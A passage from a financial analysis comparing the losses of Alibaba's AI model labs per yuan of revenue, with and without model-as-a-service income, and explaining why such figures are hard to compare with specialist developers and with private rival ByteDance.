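| September quarter, with MaaS | 8.4 | 9.3 | 1.1 |

Adding MaaS more than halves the loss per yuan of revenue in both quarters. A different gross margin changes the result much less. If MaaS earned no gross profit, the September figure would be 1.2. The adjustment assumes that the cloud segment pays the labs no fee for their models.

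Even the adjusted figures are not directly comparable with a specialist developer's net loss. A recently listed company's net loss can include large changes in the accounting value of shares it sold to early investors. Operating loss before share-based pay is a better match for adjusted EBITA.

Computing costs also differ between developers. A developer that rents servers pays a price that includes its supplier's profit, while any profit Alibaba's cloud segment makes from serving the company's own labs stays within the group. Alibaba's labs could therefore report the same loss per yuan of revenue as a developer that rents servers, but cost their owners less.

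ByteDance may be the Qwen app's most important rival, but it is private and does not publish quarterly accounts. It is therefore unknown whether ByteDance loses more or less money per user than Alibaba.
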